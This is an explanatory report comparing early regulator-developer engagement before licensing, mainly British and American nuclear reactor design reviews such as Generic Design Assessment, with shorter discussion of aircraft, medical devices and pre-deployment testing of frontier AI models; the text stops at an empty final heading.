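# Early engagement between regulators and developers before licensing: reactors, aircraft, medical devices and frontier AI

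## What is pre-licensing engagement, and why would anyone want it?

Pre-licensing engagement is structured contact between a regulator and the developer of a new technology before the developer applies for permission to build, sell or operate it. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medical devices all practise some version of it, and governments have begun to test advanced AI models before release. In April 2025, for example, the American reactor company Last Energy sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Hermetically Sealed Containment*, one page of text with a sketch. The company wanted to put a reactor inside a sealed structure with no openings, even for maintenance, and asked whether the NRC agreed that such a system would not affect public health and safety.

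Gallagher (2025), in *Feedback on Last Energy's White Paper*, first replied for the NRC that the page held too little technical detail for specific comments, and pointed the company to guidance on what earlier applicants had found useful to send. Last Energy submitted a revised version three weeks later. Lauron (2025), in *Last Energy's Revised White Paper*, then replied that a reactor that kept radiation hazards down to natural levels throughout its life would meet the legal standard of safety. An application for one could succeed if it included detailed analysis and justified any exemptions from current rules. Lauron singled out the rule that requires more than one barrier against the release of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms.

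Eleven weeks after its first question, the company had learned which rule was the obstacle and had spent very little to find out, but it still had no ruling. In their *Petition for Declaratory Order* (2026), the State of Florida and Last Energy later asked the Commission itself for a formal order on the company's design.

### Four forms of engagement

The developer is the organisation that designs the system, whatever the regime calls it (requesting party, applicant, sponsor, provider). A licence is the legal permission required to build, sell or operate the system. Type certificates for aircraft and marketing authorisations for medical devices are licences in this sense. Engagement before a licence takes four forms, which differ in what the regulator examines and what the developer receives.

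The lightest form of pre-licensing engagement is advice on process. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) offers it jointly with two environmental regulators, the Environment Agency (EA) and Natural Resources Wales (NRW). Under the three regulators' *Early regulatory engagement for new nuclear projects*, a developer starts with a one-day meeting, where they explain the available routes to a licence and hear the developer's plans. Up to ten workshops of two to four hours may follow. The developer leaves with a written record of the discussion. Nobody has yet judged whether the design is safe, so the record does not grant or promise permission.

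A regulator may also review an unfinished design. In the British preliminary design review, the developer picks up to six topics, usually those that carry the most risk for the project, and sends a submission on each. The regulators comment within four weeks, the developer answers within two, and they hold a workshop on any remaining issues. Last Energy went through this review with a 20-megawatt design. In 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency reported that some of the reactor's materials might not be compatible with British waste repositories, which is useful to know before ordering them. ONR also advised that the plant could in principle rely entirely on two passive safety systems, which need no outside power or operator action. To do so, the company would have to show several independent barriers to an accident and back its claims with robust evidence.

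The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) runs a similar review across 19 areas, from fuel to fire protection. Its staff look above all for fundamental barriers, which *REGDOC-3.5.4, Pre-Licensing Review of a Vendor's Reactor Design* defines as shortcomings that could bring significant risk to people or the environment and have no clear path to a solution. Britain's Generic Design Assessment is a longer, more formal review of the same kind. None of these reviews grants a licence. The Canadian conclusions do not bind the commissioners who issue licences, and the British regulators warn that a preliminary review does not indicate that a later application will succeed.

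When existing rules don't cover a new feature, the regulator may write requirements for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with special conditions, which are extra safety requirements for a novel feature of a particular aircraft. This gives the developer a rule, which carries more weight than an opinion, but the rule only settles what the developer must prove. The developer still has to prove it before getting a licence.

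The last form is testing a finished product before release. This is what governments mostly do with AI. In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a trained model by agreement with its developer. The testers can observe how the product behaves, which reviewers of drawings cannot. Their findings amount to a licence only if a law makes release depend on them. In practice, schemes also mix these forms. For example, a medical device maker can use a Pre-Submission to ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for feedback on both process and an unfinished design before applying.

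People sometimes confuse pre-licensing engagement with a regulatory sandbox. There is no agreed definition of a sandbox, but the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes its core as temporary flexibility or a waiver of rules, so that a firm can test a product under controlled conditions and supervision. Pre-licensing engagement does not waive any rules. However long Last Energy talked to the NRC, the rule on barriers would still apply until the agency granted an exemption. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some sandboxes mainly help firms understand their legal duties, which amounts to advice on process. The OECD places sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act in this group. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set them up, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

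### What each side hopes to gain

Developers want early contact with the regulator because they fear a late refusal. According to the EFI Foundation's *Making SMR Projects Blue Chip Investments* (2024), a new American reactor can take six to seven years to get from first official review to operating licence, with little certainty about whether or when the NRC will accept novel features. Several small modular reactor (SMR) designs would remove the concrete containment dome, reduce the number of staff on site, or place the reactor close to towns and factories. A company that learns in the fifth year that it needs the dome would have to redesign the plant, and early contact lets it find out sooner. The results of a review also have commercial value, since CNSC expects vendors to use them in talks with utilities that might buy their reactors.

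Regulators want to influence a design while it is still easy to change. The Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales' *GDA Step 1 of the GE-Hitachi SMR* (2024) describes the aim as reaching designers at the earliest stage, where the regulators "can have most influence". Staff who already know a design also need less time to assess the application when it comes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Regulating innovative reactor designs* identifies another benefit, which is that regulators can check whether their own regulations apply to the design. ONR uses early meetings to find out which companies are ready to proceed, so that it can put its inspectors where they are needed, and the British regulators expect to turn some applicants away after the first day.

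These claims come from the regulators that provide the service, which developers pay for, and engagement may not deliver the benefits they describe. Uptake is modest evidence that developers value it. ONR (2026) counted five companies in its early engagement scheme since 2024, four of which had applied for a fuller design assessment or declared that they meant to.

Pre-licensing talks have no legal force, which is a weakness for a developer seeking certainty but may also make the talks useful. World Nuclear News' *More countries set to join Nuward SMR joint early review* quotes a report by regulators from several countries who jointly reviewed the French Nuward reactor. The report credited the absence of binding decisions with "more open discussions". Officials can think aloud when they aren't deciding anything, and developers can admit to unsolved problems. But this candour comes with less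 public scrutiny. CNSC, for example, treats its first-phase report as commercially sensitive and publishes only an executive summary.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A regulator needs detail to judge a design, but every detail the developer settles makes the design more expensive to alter. Last Energy's first page came too early for the NRC to comment on, and in Canada a review can begin only after the vendor has laid out the basic architecture of the systems important to safety. Adding a maintenance hatch to the containment Last Energy sketched in April 2025 would have taken minutes, but the company's *Milestone Advances Microreactor Toward Criticality Under DOE Reactor Pilot Program* describes the commercial version as a sealed steel structure of 1,000 tons.

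The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's development, people can change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know the effects, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Part of the difficulty is physical, but much of it is political, because firms, workers and customers come to depend on the technology as it is and resist changes.

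History shows that the dilemma does not make every attempt at control hopeless. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) reviewed four decades of experience and found that knowledge and control vary a good deal from one technology to another. A new technology may do harm in familiar ways. If a novel factory process emits chemicals whose behaviour scientists understand, for example, a regulator can foresee much of the damage before anyone builds the factory. Harm from civil nuclear power and aviation is harder to foresee because their worst accidents are rare and have tangled causes. Parson argues that strong control makes up for weak knowledge in these two fields. Engineers build in several layers of protection, a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson adds that a few decades without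 many deaths may be too short to prove that the risk of a very rare catastrophe is under control.

This affects what we can infer from reactors and aircraft about other technologies. Collingridge was concerned with consequences for society at large, while a reactor reviewer has the narrower task of judging whether a particular machine will contain its radioactive material. Physics makes it possible to answer that reasonably well from drawings and calculations. Parson puts artificial intelligence in a harder group, weakly defined technologies, whose risks depend heavily on what people later do with them. For these, he is willing to consider intervention early in development, on weaker evidence than regulators normally demand, provided that regulators can loosen or tighten the controls as they learn.

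Collingridge wanted society to stay flexible rather than simply try harder to predict. As Genus and Stirling point out, he recommended keeping several technical options open, favouring systems that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Early engagement can support this flexibility if it leads a developer to leave room for later changes, but can reduce it if a favourable early opinion encourages the developer to commit to one design sooner.

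### Rules that prescribe a solution and rules that set a goal

A prescriptive rule tells the developer what to build or do, such as "fit two independent barriers". A goal-setting rule states the result that the developer must achieve, such as "keep the risk of a release below a given level", and lets the developer choose how. Prescriptive rules are easy to check and give developers of conventional designs a clear target, but the people who wrote them had existing machines in mind. A new design may lack the part that a rule governs, or reach the same level of safety in another way, and then the developer needs an exemption or the regulator needs a new rule.

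Last Energy's correspondence with the NRC centred on this difference. The company asked whether its design would achieve the purpose behind current licensing requirements, and expressly did not ask how the design fitted the requirements themselves. The NRC staff agreed about the purpose but returned to the requirements, saying that the company would need to justify an exemption from the rule on barriers.

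British regulators consider their own system better suited to new technologies. ONR (2020) describes its rules as goal-setting, technology-neutral and free of prescribed design solutions, and contrasts them with prescriptive regimes abroad that must change laws or rules for each new technology. This is partly right, but the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. *Innovation versus Regulation*, by the engineering consultancy TÜV Rheinland, notes that ONR still expects safety features to use proven designs and materials, which favours familiar technology even where the rules allow alternatives. The consultancy also calls the NRC highly prescriptive but notes that the agency has proposed an alternative framework based on risk and goals.

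Goal-setting rules also give developers a reason to talk to the regulator early. These rules leave the developer to show that its system is safe, usually through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Without early contact, the developer has to guess what evidence, and how much of it, will satisfy the regulator. Under prescriptive rules, a developer with an unusual design instead needs to know which rules the regulator will relax.

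### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer first decides how large the model will be and how much computing power to use to train it, and assembles the training data, choosing what to include and what to leave out. The data consists of enormous quantities of text and computer code, often with images and sound.

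The next step is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. After each batch of predictions, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. This can take weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language, facts and reasoning, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

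In further training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and sets it tasks, such as programming problems, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score. This teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long pieces of work. During training and afterwards, the developer tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and may invite outside testers to join in. The developer finally releases the model, either as a service that it runs and can later change or withdraw, or as a file of weights that anyone can download and that it cannot then recall.

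Pre-deployment evaluation comes near the end of this sequence, after the developer has spent most of the money. The nearest equivalent to a reactor company's early sketch is the training plan made before pretraining, which covers the choice of data, model size and computing power. Unlike the sketch, which shows the parts of the future machine and what each is for, the plan describes how the developer will produce the model. The developer finds out much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards.

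## How does Britain review a reactor design before a licence application?

A reactor developer can ask British regulators to review an unbuilt design years before anyone has chosen a site for it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses safety and security, while the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales assess waste and pollution. Before applying for a licence, a developer can seek their opinion through early engagement and then through Generic Design Assessment (GDA), though the law requires neither step.

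### Early engagement

The company first writes to ONR. ONR then asks the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the ministry in charge of nuclear policy, for a due diligence check on the company, and the company signs agreements to pay the regulators' costs. Before the one-day meeting that follows, ONR, EA and NRW ask the company to watch six online seminars on topics such as the structure of a British safety case. This leaves more of the day to discuss the company's own plans, such as where it hopes to build and which foreign regulators it is talking to.

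After the meeting, the regulators decide whether to continue. They consider how mature the technology is, whether the company's plans are feasible, and whether the project fits government policy. The last criterion is unrelated to safety, so a sound design could lose its place to one that ministers prefer.

A company that gets through can hold workshops with the regulators, on topics from novel features to the supply chain, or go straight to a preliminary design review. The review follows a fixed timetable for each submission. About four weeks before the due date, the regulators meet the company to set out what they expect on that topic. They send comments within four weeks after the due date, and the company answers in writing within six. The two sides hold a workshop on anything unresolved about eight weeks after the due date. Each topic therefore takes twelve weeks. ONR's *New nuclear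 power plants* (2025) gives six months as the likely length of a review with six submissions, so several have to run at once.

ONR suggests that the company include topics where it already suspects a gap. Inspectors can expose faults, and they may also save the company money by pointing out where it is over-engineering the plant or can reuse work it did for a foreign regulator.

At the end, the regulators report how confident they are that the design can meet British expectations, using a three-level scale. The highest level means they have found gaps but do not expect them to hold the design back. The middle level means the gaps cast doubt on the concept itself, though the company could probably close them with a lot of work. The lowest level means the design has little prospect of meeting expectations without major changes. A company that learns this after six months has lost much less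 than if it had found out three years into a GDA.

### The three steps of GDA

Developers also enter GDA through the ministry. They apply there with information about their finances and governance, and a minister then writes to the regulators to request an assessment. Under ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), the regulators alone decide whether to begin an assessment and whether to continue it.

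Each step is more detailed than the one before. The table compares ONR's indicative times with the schedule for the Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor and the first small modular reactor to enter the process. The schedule comes from ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), which put the whole assessment at 57 months, ending in December 2026.

| Step | What happens | ONR's indicative time | Rolls-Royce SMR |
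|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | Both sides agree the scope and timetable, and how the developer will close the gaps it already knows about | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | ONR looks for faults that could rule the design out | 12 months | 16 months |
| 3. Detailed assessment | ONR examines the evidence behind the safety and security claims | 24 months | 29 months (planned) |

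ONR inspectors examine a sample of the safety case rather than all of it. They sampled more than 900 submissions in Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce assessment, and agreed a schedule of more than 1,000 documents for Step 3. They review the main claims broadly, then examine the evidence in detail where a weakness would be most dangerous or the design is most novel. This is efficient, but it relies on the sample to reveal any general weakness in the rest of the safety case.

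ONR also needs a stable design to assess, so during Step 2 the developer freezes the design at an agreed date, the design reference point, and puts later changes through a formal control procedure. Rolls-Royce SMR froze its design in December 2023. Engineers had started work on it in 2015, and no regulator examined it until GDA began seven years later, in 2022. That was still well before construction, but early engagement can begin sooner in a company's design work.

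Since the regulators revised the process in 2019, a developer can also stop after Step 2. It then receives a GDA statement on whether ONR found any fundamental obstacle. GE Hitachi and Holtec both chose this route for small reactors. Holtec finished Step 1 in about nine months, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*. But ONR must still do the detailed assessment if someone wants to build the reactor. It then does so for a particular site, when a customer has already committed to the design and changes cost more.

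ONR does not accept requests that are too narrow, such as assessing a single safety system in isolation, because it cannot judge the system without the plant around it. It also wants a design to be mature enough to limit the risk of its inspectors "becoming part of the RP's design process" (the RP, or requesting party, is the developer). Inspectors who helped design the plant would later have to judge their own ideas.

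### Queries, observations and issues

Inspectors raise three grades of question. A regulatory query asks for clarification or more information, and need not imply that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that requires new work from the developer. A regulatory issue identifies a shortfall serious enough to prevent approval of the design. If the developer does not answer a query satisfactorily, the regulators can turn it into an observation or an issue, and the developer must then submit a resolution plan.

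By the end of Step 2, ONR had raised two observations and no issues about the Rolls-Royce design. It raised more observations as its inspectors moved on to detailed evidence. The seventeenth, *Demonstration of Best Available Techniques (BAT) for the Rolls-Royce SMR design* (2026), followed from query number 2,429, so the great majority of questions never go beyond the lowest grade, the query.

ONR has closed Observation 11, which concerned conventional health and safety, the ordinary dangers of industrial work such as falls from height, confined spaces and heavy lifting. Designers influence these dangers long before anyone works on site. For example, the position of a valve determines whether a worker needs a ladder to reach it. On 19 June 2025, ten months into Step 3, ONR set out its concern in *Demonstration of consideration of conventional health and safety risks during the design* (2025).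 The company had three weeks to acknowledge the observation and seven weeks to agree a plan.

ONR wanted evidence that Rolls-Royce SMR had considered these risks while designing the plant, and an explanation of how the safety case would show this. The company first had to define the scope of this part of the safety case and describe it in detail. On 6 August 2026, ONR closed the observation in *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-011* (2026) because the company had submitted what it had promised and ONR judged the response adequate. This doesn't establish whether the company changed any part of the plant's design, since a developer can sometimes provide the demonstration ONR asked for by explaining its existing design better.

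The exchange took almost 14 months, which seems to be normal. ONR took almost 15 months, starting in August 2023, to close an observation about the analysis of accident probabilities (*Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-002*, 2024). It took more than 14 months to close one about decommissioning, in June 2026 (*Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-006*, 2026). Each of these periods is about half of the 29 months that the step should last. Observation 17 went out in March 2026, nine months before the planned end of the assessment, so both sides would have to work faster than usual to close it in time.

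### What a Design Acceptance Confirmation promises

If Step 3 goes well, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC). This means ONR is confident that an operator could build and run the design safely and securely on any site that fits a set of assumptions about earthquakes, extreme weather, the nearby population and other conditions. If significant but solvable problems remain, ONR can issue an interim DAC that lists them, and construction cannot start until they are resolved. ONR can also refuse to issue either.

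The Environment Agency's counterpart is the Statement of Design Acceptability, which covers environmental protection and also has an interim form. The agency's *GDA Step 1 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2023) commits it to consulting the public before it decides.

A DAC is not legally binding, and a company can apply for a site licence without one. Even with a site licence, the company needs separate permission from ONR before it starts building the parts of the plant that matter for nuclear safety. The operator also needs environmental permits for the site.

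A DAC is more useful in practice than its legal status suggests, because ONR undertakes not to reassess at a particular site anything it has already assessed in GDA, unless the design has changed. A customer who wants design changes may lose part of this benefit, because ONR may have to reassess whatever the changes affect. A DAC lasts ten years, after which the developer can apply to renew it, but ONR may reconsider it sooner if important new information emerges. ONR leaves some questions, which it calls assessment findings, for the future operator. These often depend on the site or on equipment that nobody has bought yet.

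### Incentives on each side

ONR starts work only after the developer agrees to pay its costs, including those of any outside specialists and research it commissions to check the developer's work. The developer owes this money regardless of what ONR concludes. Charging discourages companies from using inspectors as free consultants and encourages them to send complete documents the first time, since every extra round of questions adds to the bill. ONR expects the developer's own spending to be much higher than the regulators' charges, so a full GDA is a serious commitment for a small company.

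Either ONR or the developer can stop the assessment. ONR reviews readiness between steps and does not proceed if the developer's documents or staff are not good enough. Because the process is voluntary, the developer can withdraw, as two did during the first round of assessments. A developer that disputes a decision can take its case to the inspector's managers and ultimately to the Chief Nuclear Inspector. If it is still dissatisfied, it can ask for a formal review, but this covers only how ONR reached the decision.

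Outsiders can follow a GDA fairly closely. The developer must publish its safety case on a website, without commercial secrets or security-sensitive material, and respond to relevant comments that the public sends it. Rolls-Royce SMR invites comments in this way. ONR's *Regulatory observations and resolution plans* lists the observations on the design, with the company's plan for resolving each and a letter for each one ONR has closed. The regulators consider the relevant public comments and the developer's replies, but they alone make the decision.

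Early engagement is less open, so the public learns least about a design when it is easiest to change. The regulators promise to publish only a list of the companies that take part, though they have also reported some of their findings on Last Energy's design.

### Judging a feature with no precedent

ONR can advise on a reactor unlike any it has seen because its rules mostly set goals. Its inspectors work from its Safety Assessment Principles, which cover many kinds of nuclear facility and which ONR has checked against international standards. A developer may show that it achieves equivalent safety by other means, as ONR does not treat the principles as design rules. British law also requires the developer to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Broadly, this means reducing risk until the cost and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to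 the benefit.

In the Rolls-Royce SMR, for example, most of the buildings around the reactor stand on a concrete slab that rests on flexible bearings, which are meant to protect the plant from the sideways shaking of an earthquake. In ONR's *Reliability claims and methodology for seismic isolation system* (2025), the inspectors noted that no British nuclear plant had used such a system and that only France and South Africa offered any precedent. No nuclear standard covered the detailed design and testing of the bearings. The company proposed to test them under a general European standard for earthquake bearings, which does not cover nuclear use.

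ONR had no rule on bearings, but it did have a principle that a developer who borrows a standard should strengthen it as far as the importance of the part requires. These bearings hold up equipment in the highest safety class, so ONR asked how reliable they would be if they passed the proposed tests. The company planned to answer by calculating the probability of failure. ONR thought this could work but found a gap. The company did not expect to test any bearings to failure, so it was unclear how it would know the load at which they typically fail or how much that load varies between bearings.

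The engineering firm Arup (2023) had already studied the use of such bearings in small reactors for ONR, including their reliability and their behaviour in earthquakes stronger than the plant's designers had assumed. The inspectors raised their concern during Step 2 and again in a query. When the company said it did not plan to develop its method during GDA, they issued an observation in April 2025. ONR asked the company to state what the bearings must withstand, to work out how far the proposed tests fell short of proving that they could, and to outline better tests.

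The company answered with *Resolution Plan for RO-RRSMR-008* (2025), and ONR had published no closure letter by February 2026. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the construction company Skanska completed a demonstrator of the pedestal that carries a bearing. ONR's questions may not have prompted the work, since a company with an unfamiliar component would probably build a prototype anyway. Inspectors could work out from the principles what to ask about the bearings, but answering those questions still depends on tests.

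Every reactor that has received a DAC is cooled by water, but designs with other coolants are now entering GDA. TerraPower's Natrium, which uses liquid sodium, began the process in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process*, 2026). Three months later the government asked the regulators to start assessing the Xe-100, which is cooled by gas (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). ONR believes it could at best halve its usual assessment time for a mature design that an established foreign regulator has already assessed. It expects fewer chances to save time on the first example of a new technology, when the developer has yet to produce the evidence.

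## What did reactor design reviews change, and what did they cost?

British regulators have taken four reactor designs through a full Generic Design Assessment (GDA) since 2007. Only the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French companies EDF and AREVA, is under construction in Britain. The completion dates below come from ONR's *Active assessments*, and the costs from ONR (2022), a reply to a freedom of information request.

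| Design | Assessment | ONR's cost | Fate in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 2007 to December 2012 | £31.0m | Under construction at Hinkley Point C |
| AP1000 | 2007 to March 2017, with a pause | £34.5m | Not built |
| UK ABWR | 2013 to December 2017 | £34.0m | Not built |
| UK HPR1000 | 2017 to February 2022 | £41.9m | Not built |
| BWRX-300 (two steps only) | 2024 to December 2025 | Not in the 2022 release | Not chosen for the first state-backed project |
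| Holtec SMR-300 (two steps only) | 2023 to March 2026 | Not in the 2022 release | Proposed for Cottam, Nottinghamshire |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022, unfinished | Not in the 2022 release | Three units planned at Wylfa, Anglesey |

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spent £141.4 million on the four full assessments. For comparison, ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) gives a budget of £110.8 million for that year. The assessment figures include the outside specialists ONR hired, but exclude the environmental regulators' costs and the developers' own spending, which ONR did not know. ONR also gave no price year, so inflation may explain part of the rise in spending from the EPR to the HPR1000.

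In January 2024 EDF estimated that Hinkley Point C would cost more than £30 billion in 2015 prices, roughly a thousand times what the Office for Nuclear Regulation spent on assessing the design. The fees for the Generic Design Assessment were therefore too small to make the plant much more expensive. If the assessment did add much to the cost, it did so through design changes or lost time.

### Open issues and unbuilt plants

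In December 2011 ONR gave interim approval to the first two designs it assessed, the EPR and the AP1000, a design by the American company Westinghouse. It listed issues to resolve before construction, 31 for the EPR and 51 for the AP1000. EDF and AREVA resolved the EPR issues within a year. Westinghouse, which had no British customer, stopped work until 2014 and finished in 2017.

By that interim approval, the EPR had cost ONR £23.5 million and the AP1000 £23.0 million. Closing the open issues cost another £7.5 million for the EPR and £11.5 million for the AP1000, a little under £250,000 per issue in each case. The AP1000's higher closing cost therefore seems to reflect the number of issues more than their difficulty.

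Plans to build three of the four approved designs in Britain were then abandoned or stalled, for reasons unrelated to the safety assessment. Toshiba, Westinghouse's former owner, abandoned its plan for AP1000s in Cumbria in 2018. Hitachi gave up its plan for ABWRs at Wylfa in 2020, after it failed to agree financing with the government. The plan for a Chinese HPR1000 in Essex stalled as ministers turned against Chinese involvement in nuclear power. Design approval removes one risk from a project, but the developer still needs a site, a customer and financing.

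The same can happen to small reactors. The state company Great British Energy – Nuclear did not select GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 for its first project. ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) reports that ONR has since stopped active work on the design in Britain. Holtec has better prospects. Modern Power Systems' *Regulators complete assessment of Holtec SMR reactor* reports that the regulators found no fundamental shortfall in its design across 21 technical topics. Holtec, EDF and the property company Tritax want to build the reactor on the site of an old coal plant to power data centres.

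The Rolls-Royce assessment has not finished. The regulators first planned for it to take 53 months and end in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses*. They later planned for 57 months, ending in December 2026. Pynn (2026), in *Regulating modular nuclear reactors*, wrote for the Environment Agency in July that the design was still in Step 3 and that the public consultation would open in February 2027. The agency has committed to consulting before it decides, so the assessment cannot finish in December, and Pynn gave no new end date.

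The slippage won't necessarily delay the first plant, because the final investment decision for Wylfa is not due until 2029, according to World Nuclear News. However, Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract in April 2026 to begin design work for that site, so any late change to the generic design would now affect that work too.

### A backup without software

The best-documented design change was to the EPR's control and instrumentation systems. These systems let operators monitor and control the plant, and they shut the reactor down automatically if conditions go beyond normal limits. Where a failure could have severe consequences, designers provide at least two systems, each able to stop an accident by itself.

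In the EPR that EDF and AREVA first proposed for Britain, all of these systems ran on software. ONR (2024), a review of the regulator's own influence on the design, describes two objections. The systems were complex and highly connected, so a fault in one might disable another. They also relied on two technologies that the same company had originally developed, so both might contain the same bug and fail together, which engineers call a common cause failure. Testing cannot rule this out, because a bug can stay hidden for years until a rare combination of events triggers it.

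ONR told the companies that this arrangement would be hard to justify, and suggested they consider a hardwired backup, which uses no software. That is close to design advice, which ONR tries to avoid giving under its current guidance. The Finnish and French regulators had found the same weakness, and the three regulators published a joint statement in November 2009. By the time GDA ended in December 2012, EDF and AREVA had added a hardwired backup to the British design.

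Olkiluoto 3 in Finland already had a hardwired backup in its design, which ONR took as a sign that the effort of providing one was reasonable. The design of Flamanville 3 in France was further along when the regulators issued their statement, so EDF instead duplicated some safety functions across the two existing software systems. Three regulators saw the same problem, and the one dealing with the most advanced project accepted a solution that disturbed the design less, which is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma. ONR describes the outcome as similar, though only the hardwired version removes the dependence on software.

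The backup needed space and cooling, so it affected more than the control room. EDF's project company also reported doubling the protection system's cabinets from 18 to 36, and more electronics produce more heat. During GDA, ONR had found that EDF and AREVA had not shown that the reactor could tolerate a ventilation failure. The project company analysed this after GDA and concluded that some ventilation systems needed backups of a different type. It set up a task force in 2015, redesigned parts of the four safeguard buildings, which house safety equipment, and added a floor to two of them.

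ONR estimates that the changes to these buildings added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works. It accepts that redesigning them took a lot of effort, and that the changes it reviewed were harder to carry out than EDF and AREVA had estimated during GDA. ONR now also values the hardwired system as protection against cyberattack, because it would still work if an attacker compromised the computers.

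### 7,000 changes or 82?

In January 2024 EDF announced that Hinkley Point C would cost more and take longer. EDF said in its newsletter that it had adapted the design "to meet British regulations with 7,000 design changes", which used 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Journalists increasingly named the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as the sole cause. In its review, ONR counted 82 design changes that EDF and AREVA proposed during the Generic Design Assessment. ONR had agreed to 28 of them by the end of the main assessment, and the companies proposed the other 54 while resolving the issues that were still open.

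The two totals cover different years. ONR could not identify the 7,000 changes individually, but believes that about 5,000 date from basic design work between 2014 and 2018, and another 2,000 from detailed design in 2019. GDA ended in 2012, so the two totals may have no changes in common.

The entries also differ in size. The hardwired backup was one idea in GDA, but engineers had to work out its effects on rooms, cabling and cooling, and a project log may record each effect separately. The log also includes many trivial entries, typically changes to documents. EDF put only 7% of the 2,000 later changes, or about 140, in its top category, for changes with a potentially important safety purpose or a large effect on cost or schedule. No breakdown is available for the other 5,000.

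Some of the changes came from lessons learned at other EPR projects, some from conditions at the Hinkley site, and some from requirements of the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, which enforce different laws. EDF could fairly attribute the last group to British regulation, but not to ONR. ONR estimates that the building changes agreed during GDA added less than 5% to the concrete and steel in the main civil works contract. EDF's figures are uncertain. It told ONR that the amount of concrete, excluding marine works, had risen by about 21% since a 2010 estimate, and ONR could not establish whether the comparison with Flamanville was like for like.

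Both parties had reasons to count as they did, since EDF published its figure while explaining a cost overrun and ONR was reviewing its own record. ONR also emphasizes that EDF and AREVA never argued that a change was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, although British law allowed them to. I am wary of reading that as agreement, because a developer waiting for approval may prefer an expensive change to a long dispute with its regulator.

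ONR's figure of 82 design changes is a reasonable count of what the companies proposed during GDA, but it understates the work that followed. EDF's figure of 7,000 is far higher than the number the nuclear regulator asked for.

ONR concludes that GDA served its purpose because it identified the changes early and they have stayed largely the same since 2012. In the clearest success, EDF and AREVA added a short length of straight pipe to the primary cooling circuit, which left fewer welds that inspectors could not fully examine. ONR expects later EPRs to keep this change.

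The change to the reactor's insulation is weaker evidence for ONR's conclusion, because early warning saves money only if the developer acts on it early, which did not happen here. EDF and AREVA had proposed a fibrous material, and ONR was concerned that a burst pipe could tear it loose and that the fibres could clog the filters or reach the fuel and obstruct its cooling. Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating reactor, already used metal foil. EDF's project company also switched to metal, but it submitted the formal change only in 2020, more than seven years after GDA ended and after it had started pouring concrete for the reactor buildings. ONR does not know why the company took so long. The metal took up more room, so engineers had to rearrange equipment, and they had to test pumps again because the Flamanville data no longer applied.

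### Two American cases

Pre-application talks with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are less structured, and the developer largely chooses what to discuss. The developer can send a white paper for comment, as Last Energy did, or a topical report, which sets out a method or part of the design for formal review. Once the NRC approves a topical report, the developer can rely on it in a later application without having to justify that method or part of the design again.

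Kairos Power used this route well. It began talking to the NRC in 2018 about a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, and the NRC approved topical reports on subjects including the coolant and the main design criteria. In autumn 2021 Kairos applied to build Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee. The NRC granted a construction permit in December 2023.

Oklo started earlier but did worse. It had been in contact with the NRC since 2016 about Aurora, a very small reactor cooled by heat pipes instead of water, and had tried out a new application format with NRC staff in 2018. In March 2020 it applied for a combined licence to build and operate the reactor in Idaho. NRC staff spent much of the review asking for basic information, especially about the worst accident the reactor might plausibly suffer and which of its parts were important to safety. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application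 because Oklo had not supplied enough of that information. Oklo was free to apply again, and it returned to pre-application talks later that year.

After almost four years of contact, Oklo and the regulator had not settled what evidence the safety case needed. Kairos had formal answers to some central technical questions before it applied, which probably helped. But its application was also less demanding. Kairos asked only to build a test reactor, for which a preliminary design is enough, while Oklo applied to build and operate a power reactor in one step. The early talks alone therefore can't explain the difference in outcome.

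Holtec is taking a more gradual approach in Michigan. It began pre-application talks with the NRC in August 2022 and applied in December 2025 for permission to start limited works. The rest of its construction application is to follow within 18 months. ONR and NRC staff have observed some of each other's meetings with the company.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

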